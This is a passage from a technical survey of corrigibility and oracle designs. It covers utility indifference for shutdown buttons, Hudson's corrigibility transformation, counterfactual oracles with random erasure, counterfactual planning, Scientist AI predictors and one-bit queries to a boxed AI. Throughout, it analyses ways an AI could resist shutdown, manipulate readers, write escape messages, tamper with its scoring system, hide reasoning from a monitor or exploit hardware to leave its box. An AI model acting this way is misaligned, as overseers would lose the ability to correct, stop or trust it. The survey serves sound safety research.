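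The objection applies to the shutdown-button paper's correction, which compares worlds where someone presses the button with worlds where nobody does. Armstrong's version compares worlds where the signal gets through with worlds where someone presses the button but a random event blocks the signal. With the arm in place, the button is pressed only on tails, and a blocked signal leaves the coin on tails, so both cases are worth 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching.

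Fallenstein accepted, without a proof, that Armstrong's version seemed immune as long as the agent couldn't influence the random event. But such an agent still acts as if the signal will be blocked. It might offer someone a bet in which it loses everything it owns if the signal gets through and wins ten times as much if the signal is blocked, then make sure that someone presses the button. It would almost certainly lose everything, like the agents that bet on tails at any odds.

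### Attempts at repair

Soares and colleagues suggested that the agent might stop managing the news if it judged its actions by what they would cause, rather than by what it would expect to be true given that nobody pressed the button. Arbital's article on Armstrong's method describes several attempts to combine two goals without this problem.

One attempt gives the two goals fixed weights, such as 75% for the normal goal and 25% for shutting down, regardless of how likely the shutdown button is to be pressed. Suppose an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth. The agent commits to pressing the button if the asteroid hits and not otherwise. The asteroid then misses in every case where the button isn't pressed, and those cases have a fixed weight of 75%, so the agent acts as if the asteroid had a 75% chance of missing.

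Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered using the real chance of a press as the weight, and looking for an action that is still best after the weight is updated to reflect it. Such an action may not exist. Suppose the asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting and the chance of a press starts at 10%. Pressing if the asteroid hits seems to cut the chance of a strike to 10%, but it makes a press 99% likely. With a weight of 99%, pressing if the asteroid misses seems better, but that makes a press only 1% likely. With a weight of 1%, pressing if it hits seems better again.

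Their actual proposal cuts the causal link between the asteroid and the button in the agent's calculations, so the agent gains nothing by tying one to the other. The article raises the worry that the agent might then assign a very low probability to the real world, where the two are linked. This error differs from managing the news, but an agent with badly wrong expectations could still make very bad choices.

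More recent work has mostly looked beyond a single balanced utility function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet all five requirements across a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off and earn nothing from then on, or overwrite its rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any normal reward. This is a harsher test than the shutdown-button model, where the agent can't rewrite its own rewards.

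*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. "Non-Archimedean" means some utilities are infinitely larger than others, so no amount of ordinary work can outweigh them. This would prevent the shutdown reward from being too low when a task is unusually valuable.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, argues that earlier work hadn't produced goals that both accept correction and perform as well as the alternatives. Hudson's method gives the agent a way to refuse changes to its goal without penalty, then rewards it as if it had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Suppose reaching a target gives a reward of 10, there is a 50% chance of a shutdown request on the way, and disabling the request signal carries a penalty of 1. Under the original goal,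 the agent's expected reward is 10 if it goes straight to the target and refuses requests, 5 if it goes straight there and accepts them, and 9 if it disables the signal first. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight there and accepting requests gives 10.1, more than any other choice.

The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses and gives no weight to anything later, so it has no reason to protect its goal. Like Armstrong's correction, the method rewards the agent as if no change had happened, but the bonus makes the agent prefer accepting the change instead of being indifferent to it. Hudson also describes an extension that gives the same property to any agents the first agent creates. In Hudson's experiments, the method worked in simple grid worlds. A version given to language models as a prompt greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could get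 them shut down.

Hudson claims that this does not reduce performance, which matters because Thorstad thinks that proposed solutions to the shutdown problem reduce it greatly. But the reward still depends on predictions of what each action would be worth if the agent refused changes. Hudson also notes that the method gives the agent no strict reason to avoid blocking a change if blocking it has no disadvantage for the agent, so the builders of the update channel have to make tampering with it at least slightly disadvantageous.

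*The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how to regulate autonomous AI systems, concludes from the corrigibility results that nothing built into an agent can guarantee that it will stop. It recommends permissions that limit what a system can do, and outside controls that don't need its cooperation. This is sensible advice while no design has earned people's trust, but Soares and colleagues describe failures of particular utility functions, which don't prove that every possible design will fail.

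## Oracles that answer as if no one will read the answer

An oracle's reward has to depend on how accurate its answers are without giving it a reason to influence the people who read them, just as the concert robot's reward had to depend on the wristbands without giving it a reason to hand them out. In 2015 Armstrong suggested a general precaution based on his false thermodynamic miracles. He proposed that designers, by default, pass an oracle's output through a random process with a small chance of erasing it, and make the oracle care only about the worlds where the output is erased. The oracle then acts as if nobody will read its output, although it knows that somebody almost certainly will.

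Commenters asked why an oracle like this would send a message at all. Armstrong answered that its original utility function gives it a reason to send one, and the change keeps that reason.

Some designs can't use the precaution because they need a reader to judge the answer. A perfectly accurate answer might list the positions of trillions of atoms, so designers might require a person to confirm that it makes sense. For such cases, Armstrong suggested isolating the first reader and making the oracle act as if a nuclear bomb will go off before that person can talk to anyone else. The oracle could still gain by manipulating the first reader, but not from any effect that reader might have on the rest of the world.

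### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke turned this precaution into a complete design, which they call the counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

1. People ask about a quantity, F, that they will be able to measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random process decides whether the erasure event, E, happens. The chance is small, for example 1%.
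4. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, gets the true value of F from a source that the designers chose beforehand, and scores the answer.

The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is the scoring rule. This is the fixed reward from Theorem 13, with c = 0 and people reading the answer as the event to ignore. This reward works as long as the oracle can't influence the random process. The oracle gets no reward for a message that persuades people to release it, because they see the message only after the oracle has received a reward of zero and shut down.

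*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the same design with a coin toss as the random process. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the actual world next to a counterfactual one where no one reads the answer. The reward depends only on the counterfactual world, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual one.

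The design also deals with self-confirming predictions, forecasts that come true because people believe them. Armstrong's example is an oracle that predicts a share price of zero. Investors and customers lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. If the oracle is scored against the actual price after people have read its forecast, this forecast gets a perfect score, while an honest forecast of a volatile price would probably be somewhat off. The oracle therefore has a reason to bankrupt the company even if it has no interest in escaping.

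Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that someone who asks about future risks hopes the answers will prove false because people act on them. An oracle scored on whether its warnings came true would score highest by naming a disaster that nobody could prevent. A counterfactual oracle instead predicts what would happen if nobody received the warning, which is what people need to know to decide whether to act.

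### Why the best answer is E(F | E)

Some scoring rules don't reward honesty. Suppose an oracle gives a probability of rain, p, and scores p if it rains and 1 − p if it doesn't. If the oracle thinks rain is 70% likely, its expected score is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest when p = 1, so the oracle claims to be certain of rain.

A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of the quantity in question. A common choice is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign, so that smaller errors score higher. To see why it works here, let m = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that the erasure happens. The expected score given an erasure is then

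E(−(F − o)² | E) = −Var(F | E) − (m − o)².

The variance, Var(F | E), is the average squared distance between F and m when E happens. Since nobody reads the answer in that case, the choice of o can't affect F, so the variance and m are the same for every answer. Only the last term depends on o, and it is highest when o = m. The total expected reward is the probability of E times this expression, because unerased answers earn no reward. That probability doesn't depend on the answer either, so the best answer is still m.

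For example, suppose F will be 4 or 8 with equal probability after an erasure. An answer of 6 has an average squared error of 4, an answer of 5 has an average of (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5, and an answer of 4 has an average of (0 + 16) ÷ 2 = 8. The oracle therefore answers 6. If people read the answer before F was settled, the mean m and the variance of F could both depend on the answer o, and the oracle might do better with an answer that made F easier to predict.

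Armstrong and O'Rourke give a whole family of proper scoring rules. For any smooth, strictly convex function g, meaning one whose graph always curves upwards, the score is

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o).

The score's expected value given an erasure is g(o) + (m − o) × g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so the expected score is highest when o = m. If g(o) = o², the score is F² − (F − o)². This leads to the same answer as the squared error, because the oracle can't affect F² after an erasure.

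The same scores also work for less numerical questions, such as which outcome is the most likely and how likely it is. The oracle names an outcome and a probability, and the automatic system scores the probability as a forecast of whether that outcome occurs. With g(o) = o², an honest probability p has an expected score of p². If the possible outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their expected scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle names the first and gives its true probability.

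### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small simulation. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network's only input was the company's identity. When the forecast was erased, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. When the forecast was public, investors and consumers reacted to it, and the company's profit became 0.7 times what it would otherwise have been plus 0.6 times the forecast.

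For a company that would have made 6 without a forecast, the possibilities look like this:

| Published forecast | Resulting profit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The counterfactual oracle forecasts a profit of 6. If people read this forecast, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A self-confirming forecast x must satisfy x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, so x = 4.2 ÷ 0.4 = 10.5.

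The network learned only from erased forecasts. Its average squared error on these fell to zero, because the profit after an erasure never depended on the forecast and the network could learn all 26 values. Its error on published forecasts didn't fall to zero, because publishing a forecast raises the profit by 30% of the predicted amount. Even a perfect counterfactual forecast is therefore too low by that much, which gives an average squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies. More training can't remove this error, because the network is trained to predict the profit after an erasure and already does so correctly.

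The simulation shows this gap clearly, but it provides little evidence about safety. The network could not represent readers or escape, and it got no feedback from published forecasts, so it couldn't have learned to make them come true. A network trained on published forecasts would have been a useful comparison, since it might have learned to predict 10.5.

Whether the gap matters depends on what people do with the answer. If they know how readers respond, they can work out that a forecast of 6 will lead to a profit of 7.8. But if they publish 7.8 instead, the profit becomes 8.88. Repeating the correction leads them to 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that the oracle doesn't choose.

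### What the erasures cost

At an erasure rate of 1%, it takes about 10,000 questions to get 100 scored answers. People read the other 9,900 or so, but the oracle doesn't learn from those. A higher rate would speed up learning but leave people with fewer answers to read. At 50%, 100 scores would take about 200 questions, but people would never see half of the answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions in one episode and add the scores together. If the episode is erased, all the answers are scored but no one sees any of them, so the proportion of wasted answers stays the same. People can start a new episode as soon as an unerased one ends. An erased episode lasts until the true value is known, which could be three months for the share price.

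Each question must also have an answer that an automatic system can score without anyone reading it. Suppose people ask whether a medical treatment will work. If they would test the treatment only after reading a favourable answer, they won't test it when the answer is erased, and the system will have no result to score the answer against. They therefore have to commit to testing the treatment whenever the answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read is limited by how well the unread answers are scored.

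A commenter on the 2015 proposal raised a different problem. If companies and traders rely on an oracle, its counterfactual answer describes what would happen if they suddenly lost it, so the more people depend on the oracle, the less its answers apply to the real world. An oracle asked about next month's stock market might predict the panic caused by its own silence. If asked what an enemy will do, it might describe an attack on a country whose defences are in chaos because the country has lost its source of predictions.

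This problem seems manageable if erasures are routine and affect only one question at a time, because people would have a plan for a missing answer. It gets worse as erasures become rarer. If only one answer in a million were erased, an erasure would be an extraordinary event, and the oracle would have to predict how people react to it. Designers who choose a very low rate to waste fewer answers would also make the answers less useful.

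### Asking a second oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out the natural plan of asking another oracle when an answer is missing. Let E₁ be the erasure of the first oracle's answer and E₂ the erasure of the second's. People want to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when neither answer has any influence. The first oracle gives E(F | E₁), which depends on what people would do after its answer is erased. If they would then read a second oracle's answer, that answer affects the first oracle's forecast.

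Suppose several oracles forecast the profit of the company that would have made 6, and people consult the next oracle in line whenever an erasure hides a forecast. The last oracle has no successor, so it forecasts 6. If the second-to-last oracle's forecast is erased, people will almost certainly publish that 6 and the profit will be 7.8, so that oracle forecasts about 7.8. The one before it forecasts about 8.9. With a long enough line, the first oracle's forecast approaches 10.5, the self-confirming value that the design was supposed to avoid, even though none of the oracles has tried to manipulate anyone.

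A commenter in *Oracle paper*, the forum thread where Armstrong presented the design, suggested making the oracle assume that all future answers will also be erased, so that people could repeat a question as often as they liked. Armstrong was doubtful, because the oracle would then be predicting a world in which every attempt to get an answer had failed. If 1% of answers are erased, three erasures in a row have a one in a million chance, and the person asking would be very frustrated. He preferred to keep erasures rare and forbid repeated questions.

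That works for one group with one oracle. But a commenter on a later post pointed out that if several groups each built a counterfactual oracle for the stock market, with separate random processes, people would still read the other oracles' forecasts whenever one was erased. The oracles would then learn from each other's influence and might make manipulative predictions. The groups could avoid this by sharing one random process, so that all the forecasts were erased together, but competing companies would have little reason to cooperate.

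### Training on a random sample of questions

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* translates the design into ordinary machine learning. In supervised learning, a training program adjusts a system to bring its answers closer to the correct ones, called labels. An erased question is a training example, and a question whose answer people read is ordinary use. The label must come from a process that the system's answer can't affect. The training is online, meaning it continues while the system is in use.

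Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described a similar scheme in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers normally train a system on labelled data and then deploy it. This can go wrong if the world changes, or if the training data contains patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Christiano proposes labelling a random sample of the questions that come up during use, chosen only after the system has answered them. If the system can't predict which questions will be in the sample, it can't behave differently in training and in use.

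He had in mind a system that does what it predicts a person would tell it to do. Occasionally someone asks the person, and the reply becomes the label. The person doesn't need to see the prediction first, so the system can't influence the label.

Random sampling has an advantage over testing a system in advance, but it protects much less against rare disasters than against common mistakes. Suppose an oracle gives a catastrophic answer to one question in 10,000. At an erasure rate of 1%, there is a 99% chance that people will read the first such answer instead of it going to the scoring system. Even if that answer is erased and scored, the scoring system measures only accuracy, so an accurate answer that would do enormous harm gets the highest score.

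*Problems with counterfactual oracles* examines how a reward of zero affects a system that is still learning. With squared errors, the highest possible score is zero, so an unscored answer, which also receives zero, looks perfect. It looks better than a good answer that was erased and turned out to be off by 1. Because erasures are random, enough data would correct this, but it could take a very long time if erasures are rare. Armstrong and O'Rourke's network avoided the problem by skipping the training step whenever people read the answer.

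A participant in the same discussion worried that an oracle might produce an escape message by chance early in training, when its answers are still close to random and people read nearly all of them. Another replied that this was very unlikely, because nothing in the training pushes the oracle towards such messages. That seems right, and designers could also train the oracle for a while before letting anyone read its answers.

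Securing the scoring system is a harder problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate it. The post on supervised learning treats this as easy, because the system only has to measure the distance between two numbers, but its author later saw a difficulty in the comments. A network might learn to make its answer match the label, or it might learn to make the scoring system record a small error. These two networks would behave identically until they had a chance to tamper with the scoring system. Even a network that aims to match the label might break out of its box and change the label. The designers would need a network that treats the label as beyond its influence, even when it isn't. This is a form of effective disbelief, but they would have to get it from training instead of writing it into a reward function.

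### Would an oracle think beyond its own question?

A commenter in *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that answers every question with an escape message. People would eventually read one, and the oracle would get its maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic, meaning that it covers only the current question. The episode is already over when people read the message, so the oracle that wrote it gets nothing from the escape. The commenter wondered whether this assumed that the AI would cooperate. Armstrong answered that the designers give the oracle its reward, so in theory they can make it episodic, and they can also train the oracle episodically if it needs training.

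This reply is enough for an oracle that considers only what its own answer will cause. Another commenter pointed out that an oracle might also treat its answer as evidence about what similar oracles did earlier, even though it can't change what they did. It could reason that if it writes an escape message, earlier oracles in the same position probably did too. One of them may then have escaped, and might free the current oracle in the moments before it shuts down.

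When erasures are rare, accuracy adds so little to the oracle's expected reward that even a weak argument for escape could outweigh it. Suppose an accurate answer scores 1, a useless one scores 0, and being freed is worth 1. With a 1% erasure rate, accuracy adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, so the oracle would write an escape message if doing so raised its estimated chance of being freed by more than about one percentage point. With a 50% erasure rate, that estimate would have to rise by about 50 points.

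The objection doesn't apply to an oracle that follows causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. So the design must specify how the oracle makes decisions as well as how it is rewarded. This is a substantial added requirement, because designers who train a system don't directly choose its decision theory.

They don't directly choose how far ahead it looks, either. A commenter on the supervised learning post described a training method that completely scrambles a network whenever it fails a question and leaves it unchanged whenever it succeeds. Over time, this method would favour networks that made future questions easier, because they would fail less often and so last longer. This would happen even though the method looks episodic, since each decision depends on a single question.

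Standard training methods instead make a small adjustment after each question, in the direction that would have reduced the error on that question, so a change that makes the current answer worse and future ones better would tend to disappear. Others in the discussion weren't fully reassured, because a network with goals that extend past the current question might be simpler, or easier for training to find, than one whose goals end with it. The concern is reasonable, but it applies to training in general, and the erasures neither cause nor solve it.

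### Erasing the answer only in the model

Holtman's design, which needs no real erasures, is a planner with two models of the world. The learning world is its best model of reality. The planning world is a copy in which people always see a blank screen, whatever the oracle answers. The oracle looks for the answer that would be most accurate in the planning world, then displays it on a real screen.

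For the company that would have made 6, the planning world has no public forecast and a profit of 6, so the oracle displays 6. The counterfactual oracle gives the same answer, with the same effect on the real profit, but here people see every answer. The oracle has no reason to manipulate them, because in the world it plans for, they never see anything it writes.

The drawback is that the oracle has to learn what happens after a blank screen without any examples of one. Holtman suggests using records of times when people got an answer to an unrelated question. If they asked about rainfall, the answer contained no information about the company, so the company's profit that month shows what happens without a profit forecast. This works only if the other answer is uninformative. A drought forecast could easily affect a food company's profits.

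Holtman regards Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures as a kind of exploration, where a system tries something to find out what happens. This suggests a sensible compromise where the oracle plans as if its screen will be blank, and people occasionally erase an answer to check that the model is right. The rule about repeated questions still applies. If the people in the planning world would respond to a blank screen by consulting another oracle, the planner must account for that.

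### Asking a predictor about a world without its predictions

More recent work applies the idea to predictive systems that have no reward to maximise once in use. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests asking such a system what will happen given that a random number generator has produced a number that means "ignore the predictor's output". A deceptive AI couldn't manipulate a truly random number. The prediction would describe a world where the predictor has no influence, much as if its answer had been erased. The proposal also requires that people in that world use no other predictors' answers, because problems arise when AI models simulate each other. This requirement is a stricter form of the rule against asking a second oracle.

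*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar suggestion for Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. People could ask it for the probability of an event on the assumption that its output is immediately deleted. If this assumption contradicts the system's training data, calculating the conditional probability means dividing by zero, so the result is undefined and any answer could count as correct. Armstrong found the same problem when he considered editing an AI's prior. Occasionally erasing the output for real would help here too, since the system's data would then include cases where the assumption was true.

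The proposal adds a second copy of the system, which judges whether revealing the first copy's answer could do harm but can't change that answer. This check addresses a weakness of the counterfactual oracle, which has no reason to write a harmful message but also no reason to avoid writing one by accident.

### Predictors trained without a stake in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop Scientist AI further and put the safeguard in the training process. They want a predictor that has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They train it on a fixed set of data, and never adjust it or choose between versions of it based on what happened after people used its predictions. If developers later record those effects, they can use the records only as data for a new round of training. Bengio and colleagues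 call this consequence-invariant training.

Both this design and the counterfactual oracle stop training from rewarding a prediction for its effects on the world. The counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads, while the predictor of Bengio and colleagues learns only from data that its own predictions couldn't have affected. Their predictor can therefore also answer questions about a world where people read the prediction. It treats a published prediction as something imposed from outside and works out what would follow. For the company, it could report that a published forecast of 6 would lead to a profit of 7.8, and that a forecast of 10.5 would lead to a profit of 10.5.

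Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of which forecast to publish to separate software that follows explicit rules, which people can inspect. If several forecasts would come true once published, the software might choose the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none would, it looks for one that comes close. The software also withholds any answer whose predicted risk of harm exceeds a limit.

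But the software gets its estimates of harm from the same predictor, so a dangerous predictor could get past it by consistently underestimating the danger. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor. They group all possible predictors by how far they are from the ideal. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability is at most one in a million.

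The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R. Their size matters more, and Bengio and colleagues have arguments about it but no measurements. They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be small because nothing in the training rewards those errors directly. Both arguments are plausible, but a network that learned a general tendency to underestimate danger could make many coordinated errors at once. The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several predictors, and the method for preparing the data exists so far only as a list of requirements.

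### Answering with a range

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions altogether. Someone who reads an oracle's answer knows that the assumption "I never learn this answer" is false. If the outcome depends on what that person believes, the answer describes a world in which they never read it, not the one they are in. Heitzig thinks it is fine for an oracle to influence people, because they consult it in order to be influenced. He worries that the oracle may be able to choose between several self-confirming answers.

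In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. An answer of 10% would discourage everyone enough to make 10% correct, and an answer of 90% would make 90% correct. An answer of 80% would also come true, though only precariously. By choosing which number to give, the oracle makes a decision about the founder's future, which she didn't ask it to do.

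Heitzig's oracle gives a set of probabilities instead. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could come true if people adopted some part of the set and acted on that part. Several sets may pass this test, so the oracle always reports the smallest, which leaves it no choice among them. A theorem in lattice theory guarantees that a smallest set exists.

The answer is simple if it has to be an interval, if a higher forecast never lowers the true probability, and if a range of forecasts never provokes a more extreme reaction than the single forecasts within it. The interval then runs from the counterfactual oracle's forecast, which is the probability with no answer, to the self-confirming value that people would reach by repeatedly correcting the forecast. If the founder's chance is 40% without an answer and the corrections lead down to 10%, the oracle reports 10% to 40%. The same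 rule would give a range of 6 to 10.5 for the company's profit.

This is a neat way to combine the two answers, and it reflects the oracle's influence better than either number alone. But a range of 10% to 40% is of little use to the founder, and it leaves out 90%, which could also prove correct. Heitzig offers a second rule that includes every self-confirming probability, but it widens the range in his worked example to 10% to 90%. People still have to choose between the rules, though they can do so before anyone asks a question.

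The method also needs an estimate of how people would react to every answer the oracle might give. Only the estimate for the answer it gives is ever tested, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to the others.

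## Getting single bits of information from a boxed AI

An oracle rewarded for accuracy needs a scoring system that can measure the right answer. Armstrong (2015), in *Optimiser to Oracle*, showed how people might get answers without such a system, using an AI that isn't built to answer questions. The AI maximises whatever utility function people give it and can output only a single bit (0 or 1). People choose the utility function so that the bit the AI prefers is also the answer to their question.

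The question always has the same form. X is an event that either happens (X = 1) or doesn't (X = 0), v is a utility function, and c is a number that people choose. They want to know whether

E(v | X = 1) − E(v | X = 0) > c.

Suppose a valley has 512 houses, X is the council building a flood wall, and v is the number of houses that stay dry next winter. If the wall costs as much as 20 houses, people can set c = 20 and ask the AI whether the wall is worth building.

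### How a maximiser gives an answer

The AI sits in a box and outputs a bit, Y. A random process then decides whether to erase the bit before anyone can read it. Z = 1 means that the process erases the bit. Z = 0 means that people get to read it, which happens almost every time. Before they start the AI, the designers change v in three ways:

- They make the AI indifferent to worlds where Z = 0, so it acts as if nobody will read its bit.
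- They make it indifferent to worlds where X and Y differ, so it acts as if X will always match its bit.
- They subtract c from its utility if it outputs 1.

The AI therefore chooses its bit as if outputting 1 would get the wall built, reduce its utility by c, and have no other effect. It values outputting 1 at E(v | X = 1) − c and outputting 0 at E(v | X = 0), so it outputs 1 exactly when it estimates that the wall would increase v by more than c.

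Suppose the AI expects 70 dry houses with the wall and 40 without it. At c = 20, outputting 1 is worth 70 − 20 = 50 and outputting 0 is worth 40, so the AI outputs 1. At c = 35, outputting 1 is worth 70 − 35 = 35, which is less than 40, so it outputs 0. In both cases, the AI knows that its bit doesn't control the council.

The erasure keeps the message's effects out of the comparison. Suppose that reading a 1 would prompt residents to buy sandbags, which would save another 15 houses. If c = 35, an AI that counted those houses would value a 1 at 70 + 15 − 35 = 50 and would output 1, even though the wall itself adds only 30.

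### When the bit and the event disagree

A fixed reward is enough to make an AI ignore an event it can't influence, such as the erasure process leaving its bit intact. The designers would then have to subtract c only in worlds where the process erases the bit. If the chance of erasure is 1%, saving 30 more houses adds 0.3 to the AI's expected utility, so subtracting 20 in every world would always outweigh that gain.

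A mismatch between X and Y is harder to handle, because the AI chooses Y and can therefore affect the probability of a mismatch. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the council will build the wall, c is 0, and the AI gets 0 whenever X and Y differ. Outputting 1 is worth 0.1 × 70 = 7, and outputting 0 is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36. The AI outputs 0 because the wall is unlikely, even though it expects the wall to save 30 houses. In *Trustworthy answers via indifference*, a parallel version of the post, Armstrong acknowledges that events partly under the AI's control raise subtleties.

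His solution is to give worlds with a mismatch the value they would have if X had matched Y. Outputting 1 is then worth 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 70 = 70, however unlikely the wall is. But this correction needs the 70 and the 40, and people who already had those numbers wouldn't need to ask. They have to come from the AI. *AI utility based correlation* builds this into the way the AI compares its options. The AI rates each output by

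Σ u(w) × P(w | X = Y),

where the sum runs over all worlds w and u is the utility function in question. This is the average utility of the worlds in which X has the same value as the output. The output itself has no effect on these worlds, because the AI considers only cases where nobody reads it.

The formula selects worlds where X happens to match Y, which isn't the same as predicting what would follow if someone made X happen. Suppose the valley's flood risk is equally likely to be high or low, and the council's surveyors know which but the AI doesn't.

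| Flood risk | Dry houses with the wall | Dry houses without it | Chance that the council builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 10 | 90% |
| Low | 90 | 70 | 10% |

The wall saves 40 houses if the risk is high and 20 if it is low, or 30 on average. But if the AI learns that the council has built a wall, it can infer that the risk is probably high. It therefore expects 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 90 = 54 dry houses given a wall and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 70 = 64 given no wall. At c = 0 it outputs 0, and people who take the bit as advice don't build the wall.

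This seems to me a serious flaw in the basic method, but a coin can fix it.

The council commits to tossing a coin whenever the process erases the bit, and to building the wall if the coin lands heads. The AI considers only those cases, where whether the wall is built doesn't depend on the flood risk. It therefore expects 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 90 = 70 dry houses with the wall and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 70 = 40 without it.

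The coin also removes the need to calculate averages. X now matches Y half the time whatever the AI outputs. The AI therefore can't influence the chance of a mismatch, so a fixed reward is enough. If c applies only when the process erases the bit and X matches Y, the AI compares 0.5 × (70 − c) with 0.5 × 40, which gives the right answer. But at an erasure rate of 1%, the council leaves one decision in a hundred to chance.

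### Ten questions

One bit shows only whether the gain is above or below c, but people can change c and ask again. The difference between two counts of dry houses must lie between −512 and 512, a range of 1,024. If each question halves the remaining range, ten questions reduce it to 1,024 ÷ 2^10 = 1.

| c | Value of outputting 1 | Value of outputting 0 | Output | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
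| 0 | 70 | 40 | 1 | 0 to 512 |
| 256 | −186 | 40 | 0 | 0 to 256 |
| 128 | −58 | 40 | 0 | 0 to 128 |
| 64 | 6 | 40 | 0 | 0 to 64 |
| 32 | 38 | 40 | 0 | 0 to 32 |
| 16 | 54 | 40 | 1 | 16 to 32 |
| 24 | 46 | 40 | 1 | 24 to 32 |
| 28 | 42 | 40 | 1 | 28 to 32 |
| 30 | 40 | 40 | 0 (a tie) | 28 to 30 |
| 29 | 41 | 40 | 1 | 29 to 30 |

The tie does no harm, because if the AI had output 1 instead, the last question would have used c = 31 and the final range would have been 30 to 31, which also contains the right answer.

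The search works only if the earlier answers don't change the later ones. Suppose that after five questions residents hear that a wall looks worthwhile and stop buying sandbags. The AI now expects 35 dry houses without the wall, so the difference is 35. But people have already ruled out any difference above 32, so the AI outputs 1 for all five remaining questions and the search ends at 31 to 32. People could avoid this by having a program choose each value of c and reading only the final range themselves.

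Armstrong soon moved on to asking for numbers directly. *True answers from AI* replaces the earlier posts with a method for getting expected utilities, probabilities and conditional expectations from a boxed AI, again with a small chance of erasure. The utility function must be bounded, for example between 0 and 1. Very low probabilities remain one of the main problems, presumably because the AI has little at stake in an answer that counts only if two unlikely things both happen. A direct answer is more convenient than a search, but it doesn't reduce the amount of information that leaves the box, since choosing one of 1,024 numbers still takes ten bits.

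### What the method takes for granted

The method requires that the designers can give the AI any utility function they like, which Armstrong assumes. If the AI secretly had another goal, it would choose whichever bit served that goal, and people couldn't detect this from the bit.

They also need a definition of X that covers every case, including whether X is 1 or 0 if the council builds half a wall. The definition of v matters just as much. The AI in the example counts dry houses, so its answer doesn't account for whether a wall diverts the water into the next valley.

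The box has to be perfect, which may be the hardest condition to meet. The AI's utility still depends on v in the worlds where nobody reads its bit. If it could reach the outside world some other way, such as through a hardware flaw, it could keep more houses dry, so it has a reason to look for one. Erasing the bit does not remove that reason. A counterfactual oracle might also have a reason to tamper with its scoring system, but Armstrong's method deliberately puts an open-ended maximiser in the box.

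*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) suggests that it may be infeasible to keep a highly intelligent AI in its box, though boxing could still help with more limited systems. It also describes a way to run an AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The AI's outputs are also encrypted, and a person with the key decides whether to read them. This would suit Armstrong's method, because destroying the key would erase the bit. Encryption wouldn't stop the AI from exploiting the computer it runs on.

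Even if all these conditions hold, the bit reflects only the AI's estimate. Armstrong slightly overstates the method by presenting it as a way to get the truth out of an AI without having to define "truth". If the AI expects 70 dry houses with the wall and the true figure is 45, it will still output 1 at c = 20, although the wall adds only 5. Ten questions would locate its mistaken estimate to within one house. The method provides honesty in the sense that the AI gains nothing by reporting anything other than its own estimate.

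Armstrong's argument is theoretical, and no published experiment appears to have tested the one-bit method. The nearest proposal, in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), is to study how chess players should treat advice from a stronger program that they can't fully trust. If the best policy were to ignore the advice, that would count against using more powerful oracles. Such a study would test how well people can use untrusted advice, but not whether an AI can be indifferent to having its bit read. According to the paper, oracles are only moderately promising and will probably work for a short time at best.

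### Limiting the answers instead of the motive

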